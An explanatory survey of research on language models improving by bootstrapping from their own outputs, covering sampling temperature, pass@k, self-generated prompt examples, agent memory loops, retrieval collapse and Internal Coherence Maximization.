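# Self-improvement of language models by bootstrapping from their own outputs, and whether the gains persist

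## How a model can learn from its own answers

Bootstrapping a language model means using its own outputs to improve its later outputs. A researcher asks the model a set of questions, keeps some or all of the answers, and then either adds them to the prompt for the next question or trains the model on them. Nobody writes new correct answers. The practice is also called self-improvement, self-training or self-evolution, though these terms differ slightly in what they cover. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as a repeated process that runs without continuous human supervision but may use outside helpers, such as a teacher model or an automatic verifier.

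That allowance covers two different situations. An experiment can run the model's program to see whether it works, which is an external check because the test of correctness does not depend on the model, or it can have the model score its own program, which provides no external check. Much of the disagreement about how far bootstrapping can go arises because experiments differ in which of the two they use.

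Most of the experiments from 2025 and 2026 use open models (ones whose weights anyone can download) with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The largest commercial systems may behave differently.

### Prompts, weights and samples

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these next-token probabilities. To write an answer, a program draws a token, appends it to the text, and repeats. So for any question, the model defines a probability distribution over complete answers, and the user sees one draw from it.

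The two ways to change that distribution are changing the prompt and fine-tuning, which updates the model's weights by further training on examples of the task. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, reprints the standard illustration of prompting: a zero-shot prompt contains the instruction to translate English to French and the word "cheese", while a few-shot prompt adds solved pairs between them, such as "sea otter" with "loutre de mer". *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced the 175-billion-parameter model GPT-3, typically used 10 to 100 examples in its few-shot prompts. With the same weights throughout, GPT-3 scored 64.3% on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with a few.

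The GPT-3 paper left open whether a model learns a new task from the examples in its prompt or only recognises one it met in training. Reynolds and McDonell (2021) argued for recognition in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*. They tested French-to-English translation using BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations. With the original prompt format, a GPT-3 model of about 13 billion parameters scored 18.7 with no examples and 27.9 with ten. A plainer format, just the names of the two languages followed by colons, scored 33.3 with no examples. Adding one example to the plain format lowered the score to 27.6, apparently because the model treated the example as part of a continuing story. This is a single task, and on a smaller model the plain format without examples scored slightly lower than the original format with ten. Still, the result supports recognition, because ten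 sentence pairs can't teach much French and the plain format raised the score without any examples to learn from.

### Temperature and truncation

The sampler first adjusts the next-token probabilities using one of its settings, the temperature T. It raises each probability to the power 1/T, then divides the results by their total so that they again sum to one.

new pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the probabilities are squared to give 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01. Dividing these by their sum gives about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. At T = 2 the exponent is one half, and the result is about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the limit as T approaches zero, the sampler always takes the top token, which is called greedy decoding, and every run gives the same answer.

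Truncation discards unlikely tokens before the draw and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the example above, top-k with k = 2 and top-p with p = 0.8 both drop the third token and leave 0.78 and 0.22. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) proposed top-p in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* after looking at what GPT-2 Large wrote under other settings. Searching for the most probable text produced repetitive loops, and drawing from the full distribution produced gibberish. They blamed the gibberish on a tail of tens of thousands of tokens that are individually improbable but together are drawn often. A fixed k handles this tail poorly because the number of reasonable next tokens varies from one or two at some points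 in a text to hundreds at others.

Truncation gives the tokens it removes a probability of exactly zero, whereas temperature only makes tokens more or less likely. The difference hardly matters for a single answer, but it matters more when the samples become training data.

### Counting successes

A language model samples its answers at random, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Researchers therefore report pass@1, the chance that one sampled answer is correct, and pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a single sample is correct with probability a, then k independent samples all fail with probability (1−a)^k, so pass@k is 1−(1−a)^k.

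*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) popularized the measure with Codex, an OpenAI model fine-tuned on public code. The paper shows three programming problems on which a single Codex sample passed the tests with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. By the formula, at least one of ten samples would solve the second problem about 84% of the time, and at least one of a hundred would solve the third about 39% of the time. Across all 164 problems in the paper's set, Codex solved 28.8% with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred.

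For a set of problems, pass@k is the average of the pass@k values for each problem. Putting the average success rate into the formula gives a different result. Suppose a model solves one problem 90% of the time and never solves another. The average rate is 0.45, which gives a pass@10 above 99%, but the true figure is 50%. Even for one problem, the formula gives a biased result when the rate a is estimated from samples. Chen and colleagues therefore drew n = 200 samples per problem, counted the c correct ones, and computed 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct one.

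*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) points out that as k grows, pass@k approaches the fraction of problems that a model has any non-zero chance of solving. At large k, it is therefore a poor measure of how reliably the model solves them.

The best temperature depends on k. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because a large batch benefits from variety and needs only one success. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, studied the effect of temperature in more detail by testing four open models of up to 20 billion parameters, typically with 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. Nearly every question followed one of two patterns. If greedy decoding solved the question, the success rate fell steadily as the temperature rose. If greedy decoding failed, the success rate rose to a single peak and then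 fell.

Bootstrapping can help with questions that the model usually gets wrong but can sometimes answer correctly. At temperature zero, the model gives the same wrong answer every time, so selecting among its answers doesn't help. Sampling with some randomness occasionally produces a correct answer to select.

The gain from mixing several temperatures is less clear. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that different temperatures solve different subsets of problems, and reported that mixing them scored 7.3 points higher than using a single temperature, averaged over four small Qwen3 models and five benchmarks. Orly and colleagues also found an advantage, about 10% over any fixed temperature for at least some values of k, but most of it disappeared once they tuned the single temperature to the number of samples. The 7.3-point gain is therefore probably due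 in part to the choice of baseline.

### The shared loop

Every method of bootstrapping runs some version of the same loop:

1. Choose a set of prompts, usually problems without their solutions. In some methods the model writes these too.
2. Generate one or more answers to each, at some temperature and truncation.
3. Optionally select among the answers, for instance by running code, by taking a majority vote (the most frequent final answer among several samples), or by using the model's own probabilities as a score.
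4. Feed the result back, either into the prompt as worked examples or into the weights through training.
5. Repeat from the changed prompt or model.

One pass through these steps is called a round. To find out whether a round helped, researchers compare the model's new answers with golden labels, which are correct answers from outside the model. In a pure bootstrapping experiment, they use the golden labels only for this comparison.

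### Why should it help?

The loop seems to contain no new facts about the task. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, turn this intuition into a proof. Let X stand for the target capability and P for the model's parameters at the start of a round, both treated as random variables. The model generates data from P plus some sampling noise, and training produces new parameters P′ from P and that data. If neither step uses any signal about X other than P, the data-processing inequality applies. This is a standard theorem of information theory, by which processing a variable can't increase its mutual information with a third variable. Hence

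I(P′; X) ≤ I(P; X),

where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The result holds for any generation or training procedure that meets the assumption. Outside data or a check against true answers breaks the assumption and can add information.

Fine-tuning a model on its own answers can produce a systematic gain only if something changes the distribution of those answers before they are used for training, such as a different temperature, truncation, a better prompt, or a filter. Without such a change, when the answers are sampled at temperature 1 with no truncation or selection and the prompts stay the same, training fits the model to the distribution it already has. In the limit of infinitely many samples, the model stays the same. With a finite sample, it changes only through sampling error, which over many rounds can contribute to model collapse, a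 loss of diversity and quality.

Three explanations recur in the literature for why training a model on its own answers might help. The first is that the answers make clear which task is meant. The second, called sharpening, is that training moves probability towards answers the model already favours, which tend to be better. The third is that selecting among the answers adds information about which ones are correct.

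The inequality limits information, not test scores, so none of these contradicts it. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, treat the gain as computational, since a model may contain knowledge that ordinary sampling rarely brings out. Suppose an answer begins with token A with probability 0.6 and token B with probability 0.4. After A, the model splits evenly between two continuations, so each complete answer has probability 0.30. After B there is only one continuation, so that answer has probability 0.40. Greedy decoding starts with A and misses the most probable answer. Lowering the temperature makes that answer even less likely, because temperature acts on one token at a time and so favors A more strongly. Finding the most probable complete answer is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning that no known algorithm does it quickly for every input, but computing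 the probability of a given answer is easy. A loop that samples many answers, scores each one whole and trains on the best can therefore bring out knowledge that was already in the weights.

Small shifts in probability can also have large effects. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, consider a problem with five steps. If a model gets each step right independently with probability 0.3, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024. Raising the probability for each step to 0.7 makes it succeed about 17% of the time, roughly 70 times as often. They describe the original model as scoring zero even at pass@128. That is a little strong, since by this formula 128 samples would contain a success about 27% of the time, but few people would call such a model capable of the task. Their experiments rewarded models for correct answers. The same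 arithmetic applies to a closed loop, but a closed loop must raise each step's probability without that reward.

The Codex experiments give an early indication of how much selection helps. Codex-S, a version with further fine-tuning, solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample per problem. It solved 44.5% when the researchers drew a hundred samples and kept the one with the highest average log-probability per token, and 77.5% when they kept any sample that passed the unit tests. Selecting by the model's own probabilities therefore gained about a sixth as much as selecting by the unit tests, an external check. Only the external check adds information in the sense of the inequality, because the log-probabilities are computed from the model's own weights.

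Some researchers doubt that the inequality is the right tool here. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that classical information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, who already knows every consequence of a set of rules. For a learner with limited computation, working out those consequences creates usable information. Their leading example is AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at board games from the rules and self-play alone. I think this is right about computation, but the example applies only partly to language models. The rules of a board game determine who won, so AlphaZero has an external check on every game. Most questions that people put to a language model have no such check. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) likewise requires any system meant to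 improve itself to keep some channel through which its current model can turn out to be wrong.

### A prediction from 2022

Much of this argument appeared in an exchange on the forum LessWrong in May 2022, before most of the experiments. In *Bootstrapping Language Models*, a user called harsimony (2022) imagined a model that writes prompts for short stories, writes the stories, and then trains on them. Harsimony expected training without a filter to bring a limited gain on stories and some loss on unrelated tasks. With a filter, performance would rise until the filter could no longer tell good stories from very good ones, so the filter's quality would limit performance.

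The pseudonymous essayist Gwern replied that focusing on the filter was narrow, and that it was better to ask where new information comes from. In Go it comes from the simulator, and more computation keeps improving play. Gwern contrasted this with an OpenAI result in which a small GPT-3 model became much better at translating French after fine-tuning on sample translations from a large one. The samples contained very little information about French. In Gwern's account, the small model already held many "sub-models" of what a French task might be, with the right one ranked near the top, and fine-tuning moved it to first place. (Since the samples came from a larger model, this is not strictly bootstrapping.) Gwern extended the account to majority voting, where training on the most common of 20 answers adds no facts but penalises bad sub-models, and concluded that "this is a trick that only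 works once". Gwern thought a few more rounds might refine the gains, but that more thinking would not give the model the gender of a French noun it had never seen in training.

harsimony agreed with the one-time unlocking but defended the filter. In self-play the opponent is the filter, and it works because it is neither too weak nor too strong: a model that always beats a random player, or always loses to a superhuman one, learns nothing from the results. Gwern answered that even constant defeat is informative to a learner that studies the moves, since a superhuman opponent reveals a good move for some 80 positions per game. By this point the two were partly arguing about what to count as a filter.

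Experiments can test the prediction that bootstrapping works once. If it is right, most of the gain from a closed loop should come in the first round, and later rounds should add little unless an external check supplies new information. A better prompt should also capture part of the gain without any training.

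## Putting a model's own written answers in its prompt

The simplest kind of bootstrapping replaces the human-written examples in a few-shot prompt with the model's own earlier answers. The weights stay fixed, so any gain has to come from the prompt.

### Translation with GPT-3

An early test came from OpenAI, where Han, Babuschkin and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation with Generative Language Models Only*, built a system that translates between English and French without training it on human translations. Their procedure had four steps:

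1. GPT-3 translated 1,024 sentences in each direction from an instruction alone.
2. The researchers put three of these translations, drawn at random, into the prompt as worked examples. A smaller model of the GPT-3 family then translated four million new sentences in each direction.
3. They removed the examples and fine-tuned the smaller model on its own translations.
4. They swapped the two sides of each pair, so that the model learned to produce the original human sentence from the machine translation. This is called backtranslation. They then ran 40 more rounds of it with freshly sampled translations.

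The researchers filtered the translations only by length, dropping pairs in which one side was more than twice as long as the other. Neither the model nor an external check judged the translations. The researchers used human translations to measure the result. The BLEU scores below are for a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The rows with examples in the prompt involve no training.

| Stage | English to French | French to English |
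|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 2.8 | 19.6 |
| Own translations as examples | 14.3 | 24.0 |
| GPT-3's translations as examples | 14.3 | 23.0 |
| Human translations as examples | 13.4 | 23.0 |
| After fine-tuning on its own samples | 22.2 | 31.1 |
| After first training on swapped pairs | 34.7 | 30.5 |
| After 40 rounds of backtranslation | 39.1 | 35.4 |

The model's own translations into French were very poor, yet they worked as well in the prompt as human ones. If the model had been learning French from the examples, the human ones would have helped more, so the examples probably just made the task clear. The full GPT-3's scores also rose when its own translations served as examples, from 26.2 to 30.0 into French and from 25.5 to 31.8 into English.

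The later stages do not rely only on the model's own outputs, because backtranslation trains it to produce French sentences written by people. Sampling temperature mattered more at some stages than at others. With examples in the prompt, the 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 14.3 when translating into French at temperature 0 and 3.4 at temperature 1. But a 760-million-parameter model fine-tuned on its own samples scored about 20 regardless of the temperature used to generate them. In backtranslation, sampling at temperature 1 lowered that model's score by about seven points.

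This appears to be the OpenAI result that Gwern cited in 2022 as an example of unlocking abilities a small model already had. The smallest model, with 125 million parameters, is a poor fit for that account. It scored 0.6 on translation into French after fine-tuning on its own samples, and 34.1 after fine-tuning on GPT-3's samples. It probably learned a good deal of French from the larger model's millions of translations.

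### Choosing which answers to reuse

Errors in the examples do more harm in reasoning problems than in translation, because the model may copy an example's steps as well as its format. *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Self-Adaptive Prompting* (Wan, Sun and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with PaLM-62B, a Google model with 62 billion parameters. In the test question, Henry has 11 dollars, receives 18 and spends 10. Without an example, the model set up the right sum but answered 27. With one correctly solved problem in the prompt, it gave the correct answer, 19.

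The researchers then used an example solution that was correct but repeated its sentences several times, and the model repeated that Henry had 11 dollars without ever finishing. Another example reached the right number and then kept halving it down to zero, and the model likewise computed 19 for Henry's money and halved it to zero. When the prompt contained both the faulty example and the good one, the model answered 19 again.

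Their method, COSP (consistency-based self-adaptive prompting), tries to find good examples without golden labels:

1. Ask the model each question seven times, telling it to think step by step. The temperature was 0.7 for PaLM and 0.4 for GPT-3.
2. Take the majority vote and discard any reasoning that led to a different answer.
3. Score how much the seven answers disagree, using the normalised entropy H = −Σ p log p / log m, where p is the share of samples that gave a particular answer and m is the number of samples. H is 0 if all seven agree, about 0.41 if they split five, one and one, and 1 if all differ.
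4. Add a penalty for repetition, which is the average similarity between the phrases of the reasoning. It counts a fifth as much as H, after both are put on a common scale.
5. Pick the candidate with the lowest score, then four more, with a further penalty for resembling those already picked.
6. Put the five examples before every question, sample seven more answers, and take a majority vote over all fourteen.

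Here the only check on the answers is the model itself. Wan and Sun (2023) explain in *Zero-shot adaptive prompting of large language models* that random sampling reveals the model's uncertainty, since a model that is certain gives the same final answer every time.

COSP raised average accuracy on six arithmetic and common-sense benchmarks from 55.9% to 66.3% for PaLM-62B and from 38.3% to 54.0% for GPT-3. Prompting with five human-written examples gave 66.4% for PaLM-62B and 52.6% for GPT-3. The 540-billion-parameter PaLM gained less, rising from 80.3% to 83.8%. Extra sampling doesn't explain these gains, because the zero-shot baseline also used a majority vote over fourteen samples.

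COSP depends on the majority answer usually being right. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, GPT-3 solved 10.2% without examples and 8.7% with COSP. The paper prints four examples that COSP chose in this case, and three of them have wrong answers. An earlier method, Auto-CoT, picks a varied set of questions and ignores the quality of the answers. On the MultiArith benchmark, it lowered PaLM-62B's score from 67.2% to 9.4%. With the larger PaLM, whose answers were mostly right, Auto-CoT did almost as well as COSP on average. Agreement is also weaker evidence that an answer is right when there are few possible answers, since a model guessing between yes and no will often repeat an answer by chance.

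*Universal Self-Adaptive Prompting* (Wan, Sun and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by the same group, extended the idea to tasks without a single short answer. Its method, USP, needs only 64 unlabelled questions per task. For classification, it measures confidence from the probabilities the model gives to the labels. For short answers, it uses the same entropy as COSP. For long texts such as summaries, it samples six versions and measures how much their wording overlaps. Sometimes the model continues an article instead of summarising it, and does so consistently enough to get a very high overlap score, so USP discards texts with unusually high scores.

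The paper also tested examples drawn at random from the model's own answers, which separates the effect of selecting the examples from the effect of having any. The results on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, come from PaLM 2-M, and the others come from the 540-billion-parameter PaLM.

| Tasks | No examples | Random own answers | Own answers chosen by USP | Human examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
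| 15 classification tasks (accuracy) | 68.2 | 72.5 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| 5 short-answer tasks (exact match) | 52.4 | 58.9 | 60.6 | 62.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (accuracy) | 49.5 | 52.0 | 54.2 | 60.4 |
| 2 summarisation tasks (ROUGE-1, word overlap) | 19.3 | 19.6 | 24.9 | 26.7 |

Randomly chosen examples gave roughly three quarters of USP's gain on the classification and short-answer tasks, and about half on BIG-Bench Hard. For short answers, even the random examples were partly selected, because the pool contained only majority answers. On summarisation, almost all of the gain came from selection, but nearly all of that gain was on one of the two datasets. USP helped most on tasks where the model was initially least confident.

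### Starting from bad examples

COSP and USP build their examples once. *Zero-to-Strong Generalization* (Liu, Chao and colleagues, 2024) repeated the process, starting from deliberately bad examples. For classification, these were inputs with random labels, and for maths, they were solutions in the right format with faulty reasoning. In each round, the model answered up to 1,000 training questions, with several samples per question at temperature 0.7 for maths. The most confident answers became the examples for the next round. For maths, confidence was the share of samples that agreed on the final answer, so the selection again relied on the model's own outputs.

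The table gives accuracy on GSM8K for Llama-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. It scored 44.3% with no examples in its prompt and 55.0% with correct examples written by humans.

| Starting examples | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid reasoning | 48.8 | 51.6 | 54.5 | 50.7 | 51.9 |
| Steps out of order | 25.9 | 46.7 | 51.0 | 46.6 | 51.8 |
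| Wrong reasoning and wrong answer | 38.1 | 46.0 | 51.4 | 51.0 | 50.9 |
| Reasoning irrelevant to the question | 3.9 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.8 |

Liu and colleagues tried eight kinds of bad examples, and scores ended above 50% for all but the irrelevant ones. The average score for the other seven rose from 35.8% to 49.3% in the first round and 51.9% in the second, then stayed at about 51%. The first-round jump exaggerates the benefit because the starting examples were deliberately harmful, but even measured from the zero-shot score, that round brought about two thirds of the final gain. This is close to what Gwern predicted, though the second round also helped. A longer run of nine rounds brought no further improvement.

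The plateau may occur because choosing the most confident answers stops producing better examples. Over the rounds, the confidence of the chosen examples rose and then levelled off, but their accuracy fluctuated and sometimes fell. The result also varied by model. Averaged over GSM8K and a second maths benchmark, Llama-3-8B did slightly better with its own examples than with human ones (64.2% against 62.2%), while Mistral-7B did worse (49.0% against 53.4%).

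In each Zero-to-Strong round, the model answers every question afresh, with solutions to other questions in its prompt, whereas a model revising one answer repeatedly is shown its last attempt at the same question. *Another Turn, Better Output?* (Javaji, Gauri and Zhu, 2025) ran such revision loops for 12 turns. On coding tasks, the stronger models passed the most unit tests on the first turn (90% for Claude Sonnet 4 with one prompt), and their pass rates often fell to nearly zero by the fourth. The set-up was harsh, because after the first turn the prompt contained only the model's previous output and an instruction to improve it, without the original task. On maths, late turns sometimes helped when the instruction asked for more detail on each step.

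### Long prompts and agents

Newer models accept prompts long enough to hold hundreds of examples, but people rarely want to write that many. *MAPLE* (2025) fills such prompts with examples that a model has labelled. *Scaling Laws for Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Self-Generated Annotations* (2025) starts from a small set of correct examples, uses them to generate many more, and puts a selection of both in the final prompt. This is not a fully closed loop, because it starts from examples known to be correct.

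Agents, models that take a series of actions in an environment, can reuse records of whole tasks. In *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025) gave an agent based on GPT-4o-mini a database of 4 to 18 human-written runs, depending on the benchmark. Whenever the agent completed a training task, they added its run to the database. At each later decision, the agent saw the parts of stored runs most similar to its current situation. The environment determined whether a task had succeeded, so this loop has an external check.

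Success on new tasks rose from 73% to 89% on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. It rose from 75% to 79% on database queries and from 55% to 64% on Wordcraft, a game of combining elements. To reach 89% on ALFWorld, the original agent would have needed two or three attempts at each task. Returns diminished here as well. The first 100 training tasks raised the ALFWorld score to 84%, and 3,400 more added five points. Sarukkai and colleagues attribute this to each new example being retrieved less often as the database of examples grows.

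Some stored runs hurt later performance even with an external check. An agent can succeed despite a bad decision, and a later run may copy that decision. The researchers therefore scored each run by how often tasks succeeded when the agent retrieved it. They also grew five databases in parallel and periodically replaced the worst with a copy of the best, because early differences between databases tended to grow. With both techniques, the agent reached 93% on ALFWorld and 82% on database queries. Fine-tuning the model on the runs in these curated databases beat prompting by three points on ALFWorld and five on Wordcraft, but did three points worse on database queries.

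*Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (2025) reports that each whole run added to the prompt uses about 100,000 extra tokens, and finds that short, relevant snippets also help while adding almost none. Other systems store lessons instead of records of runs. Fang, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems*, extract tips from an agent's successes, its recoveries from errors and its inefficient runs. The system itself identifies which decisions caused a failure, so the lesson depends on the system's own judgement even where the environment reports the failure. *Beyond Outcome Feedback* (2026) lists several more methods that keep the model fixed and store its experience outside it.

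Mistakes can build up in such a memory. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes a cycle in which the agent retrieves a faulty record, makes a similar error, and stores the new run, which can then mislead it again. Replacing the stored runs with correct ones immediately improved performance under every storage policy tested. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) examines the same problem in agents that condense their experience into general lessons. An old lesson can persist even if the agent never sees it while writing a new one, because it influenced the runs on which the new lesson is based.

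### When a model retrieves its own articles

Search engines can create a similar loop without anyone intending it. Someone publishes a chatbot's answer as an article, and the chatbot later finds the article and uses it as a source. Druck and Smith simulated this loop in *RAG Collapse* in August 2026. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from retrieved documents. Druck and Smith both work at Graphite, a company with a tool for tracking chatbot prompts.

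They used 1,019 questions without a single right answer, such as which Twitch streamers are currently the best. Each simulation began with real web pages that ChatGPT or Google had cited for the question. In every round, the model wrote ten answers from the pages in its prompt, at temperature 1. It then expanded one or more of the answers into articles, under an instruction not to change their content. The simulations returned these articles to the model in one of three ways:

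- replacing every source with new articles in each round
- replacing one source per round
- adding one article per round to a pool, from which a search tool picked the most relevant passages

For questions that compare named things, Druck and Smith counted a simulation as collapsed when all ten answers in a round named the same ones. For other questions, they counted it as collapsed when GPT-5.2 judged every sampled pair of answers to be paraphrases. Of 1,528 simulations, 1,216 (79.6%) ended in collapse. On the comparison questions, GPT-5.2 Chat collapsed in 88% of simulations with either kind of replacement and 77% with the search tool, compared with 2 to 3% before it saw any of its own articles. When one source was replaced per round, Claude Sonnet 4.5 collapsed on 92% of these questions and Gemini 3 Pro on 80%. A control without self-written articles did not collapse.

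The answers narrow even without training because each article turns a probability into a fixed statement. Suppose a streamer appears in half of the model's answers. The answer that becomes an article either names the streamer or doesn't, and the next ten answers tend to do the same. In the Twitch example, one streamer went from half of the answers to all of them within five rounds, while another frequently named streamer disappeared. Nine repeats of this simulation ended with nine different lists, so much of the outcome was due to chance. Model collapse through training involves a similar sampling error, but training makes the loss of variety part of the weights. Since the weights don't change here, removing the articles would restore the original variety.

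The collapse was faster than sampling error alone would cause if the model gave every source equal weight. Replacing just one source made 23% of the comparison questions collapse by the next round, compared with 29% when all the sources were replaced. In that round, the model cited its own article 38.9% of the time, other AI-generated pages 9.4% and human-written pages 7.4%. GPT-5.2 rated the self-written articles higher on several measures, especially on how directly they answered the question. But even among sources with top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the model cited its own articles more often, by 38.2% to 13.3%.

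Druck and Smith take this as a sign that models favour their own writing. They acknowledge they can't tell whether the style or the content is responsible, and they didn't test articles another model wrote to answer the same question. An article written for exactly this question may have advantages that a five-point quality scale misses. The simulations also left out new human-written pages, which would appear on the real web and could slow the narrowing. Because the questions have no gold labels, the study measures loss of variety but can't show whether the answers became worse.

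## Why self-labelled examples help, and where they fail

A written answer in a prompt supplies a format, reasoning and a result together, so it is hard to tell which one helps. True/false labelling makes their effects easier to separate. Each item consists of a question, a candidate answer and the words "I think this claim is", which the model completes with "True" or "False". The questions and candidate answers come from an existing dataset, so the model contributes only the labels. Researchers can replace those labels with random or ground-truth ones without changing the rest of the prompt.

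Four datasets recur in these experiments. In a version of GSM8K, the task is to judge whether a proposed solution to a maths problem is correct. In TruthfulQA, it is to judge whether an answer is true, using questions that invite common misconceptions. In Alpaca, it is to choose which of two chatbot replies is more helpful and harmless, and in a collection of blog posts, it is to identify which of two posts a man wrote. The models are mostly base models, which have had no further training as assistants. Unless stated otherwise, they are Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters for GSM8K and 70 billion for the others.

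### Internal Coherence Maximization

In June 2025, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced Internal Coherence Maximization, or ICM. It searches for a set of labels that fit together, so that the model can predict each one from all the others. The score for a set of labelled examples D is

U(D) = α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, the other examples in D) − I(D).

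Here yᵢ is the label of item xᵢ, and P is the probability the base model gives that label when the prompt contains the other labelled examples. Wen and colleagues call the sum mutual predictability. I(D) is the number of contradictions between labels, and α sets the weight of predictability relative to contradictions. Wen and colleagues started with α at 50 and lowered it to 20 or 30 when the search rejected too many labels.

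Mutual predictability alone can be satisfied trivially by giving every item the same label. The consistency rule prevents this. On Alpaca, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true. On GSM8K, two solutions to the same problem can't both be right if they end in different numbers.

The paper illustrates the score with four claims: honesty is more harmless than lying, writing correct code is more harmless than hacking the tests, and the reverse of each. If exactly one claim in each pair is true, four labellings remain. The one that favours both honesty and correct code scores highest, because each of those labels makes the other more probable. Favouring both lying and hacking would also be consistent, but the model assigns it a lower probability.

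Two thousand items have 2^2000 possible labellings, so ICM can't try them all. Its search borrows from simulated annealing, a method that accepts some bad moves early on and fewer later:

1. Give random labels to a few items, typically eight.
2. Pick another item at random, favouring unlabelled items that have a consistency relation with labelled ones. The search can also return to an item it has already labelled, and so correct earlier mistakes.
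3. Give the item whichever label the model finds more probable with the other labelled examples in the prompt. If this creates a contradiction, choose the consistent pair of labels with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if it raises the score. If it lowers the score by d, keep it with probability exp(−d/T).
5. Lower T and repeat from step 2.

T is the temperature of the search, not of token sampling, and it falls from 10 at the start to 10/(1 + 0.99 log n) at step n. Suppose a new label has probability 0.9 and doesn't change the probabilities of the other labels. Log-probabilities are never positive, so with α at 50 this label lowers the score by about 5.3. The search would keep it 59% of the time at the first step, but less than 2% of the time after a thousand steps. Late in the search, a new label is therefore rarely kept unless it makes the existing labels easier to predict.

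This early tolerance helps the search recover from a bad start. On TruthfulQA with the 8-billion-parameter model, starting with entirely wrong labels lowered accuracy only moderately. Giving every item a random or zero-shot label at the start worked worse, because the search often got stuck.

The table gives accuracy on test items for Llama models, by the source of the labels in their training data or prompts.

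| Task | ICM labels | Golden labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0 | 78.1 | 75.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9 | 92.0 | 81.9 |
| Alpaca | 68.0 | 65.5 (one person's label per item) | 65.2 |
| Author's gender | 79.7 | 80.5 | 77.0 |

Without examples, the base models scored about 48% on GSM8K, 60% on TruthfulQA and 50% on Alpaca. On Alpaca, ICM's labels matched the majority vote of four people more often than individual people's labels did. On the blog posts, ICM was far more accurate than people, who scored about 60%.

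To test whether ICM's labels work only because noisy labels do little harm on these tasks, Wen and colleagues randomly flipped golden labels until they were exactly as accurate as ICM's. Prompts with the ICM labels did substantially better. ICM's mistakes probably do less damage because, unlike random flips, they follow a pattern that fits the model's existing predictions. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to how useful self-made labels will be.

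ICM can't find a standard that the model has no reason to expect. In one test, the researchers counted the poem that mentioned the sun as the better one in each pair, but asked the model only which poem was better. ICM's labels were no more accurate than random guesses.

They also used a variant of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of chatbot answers and train a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning. The resulting assistant, based on Claude 4 Sonnet, matched one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels on average, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and code. Wen and colleagues' *Unsupervised Elicitation* describes an earlier experiment with smaller Claude models, in which the ICM-trained reward model beat the one trained on human labels.

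### Taking the method apart

ICM combines several techniques, any of which might explain its results. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (January 2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, a group that includes a co-author of the ICM paper, identified five candidates:

- examples with random labels, which show the model what the task is
- bootstrapping on the model's own labels
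- labelling the questions the model is confident about first
- the consistency rule
- the search for mutual predictability

They built simple methods from the first four and left out the search. To compare results across datasets, they measured how much of the distance between no examples and golden labels each method covered:

share of the gap recovered = (method − zero-shot) / (golden − zero-shot)

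On GSM8K, for example, the model scored about 51% without examples, 61% with four randomly labelled examples and 68% with sixteen gold-labelled ones. The randomly labelled examples therefore recovered (61 − 51)/(68 − 51), or about 59%, of the gap. This share is negative for a method that scores below zero-shot.

The ranges below cover GSM8K, TruthfulQA and Alpaca. For fine-tuning, the comparison runs from the untrained model to one fine-tuned on golden labels.

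| Source of the labels | Examples in the prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with the consistency rule | 83–100% | 91–99% |

In the first row, the fine-tuned model trained on the labels it predicted when its prompt contained randomly labelled examples, not on the random labels themselves.

Random labels carry no information about which claims are true, so their effect must come from something else in the examples, which show the model what sort of claim to assess and that it should reply "True" or "False". Reynolds and McDonell saw the same effect in translation, where a clearer format helped as much as ten solved examples. On Alpaca, a single randomly labelled example brought accuracy within one point of few-shot prompting with correct labels. Four such examples raised the TruthfulQA score by about 13 points.

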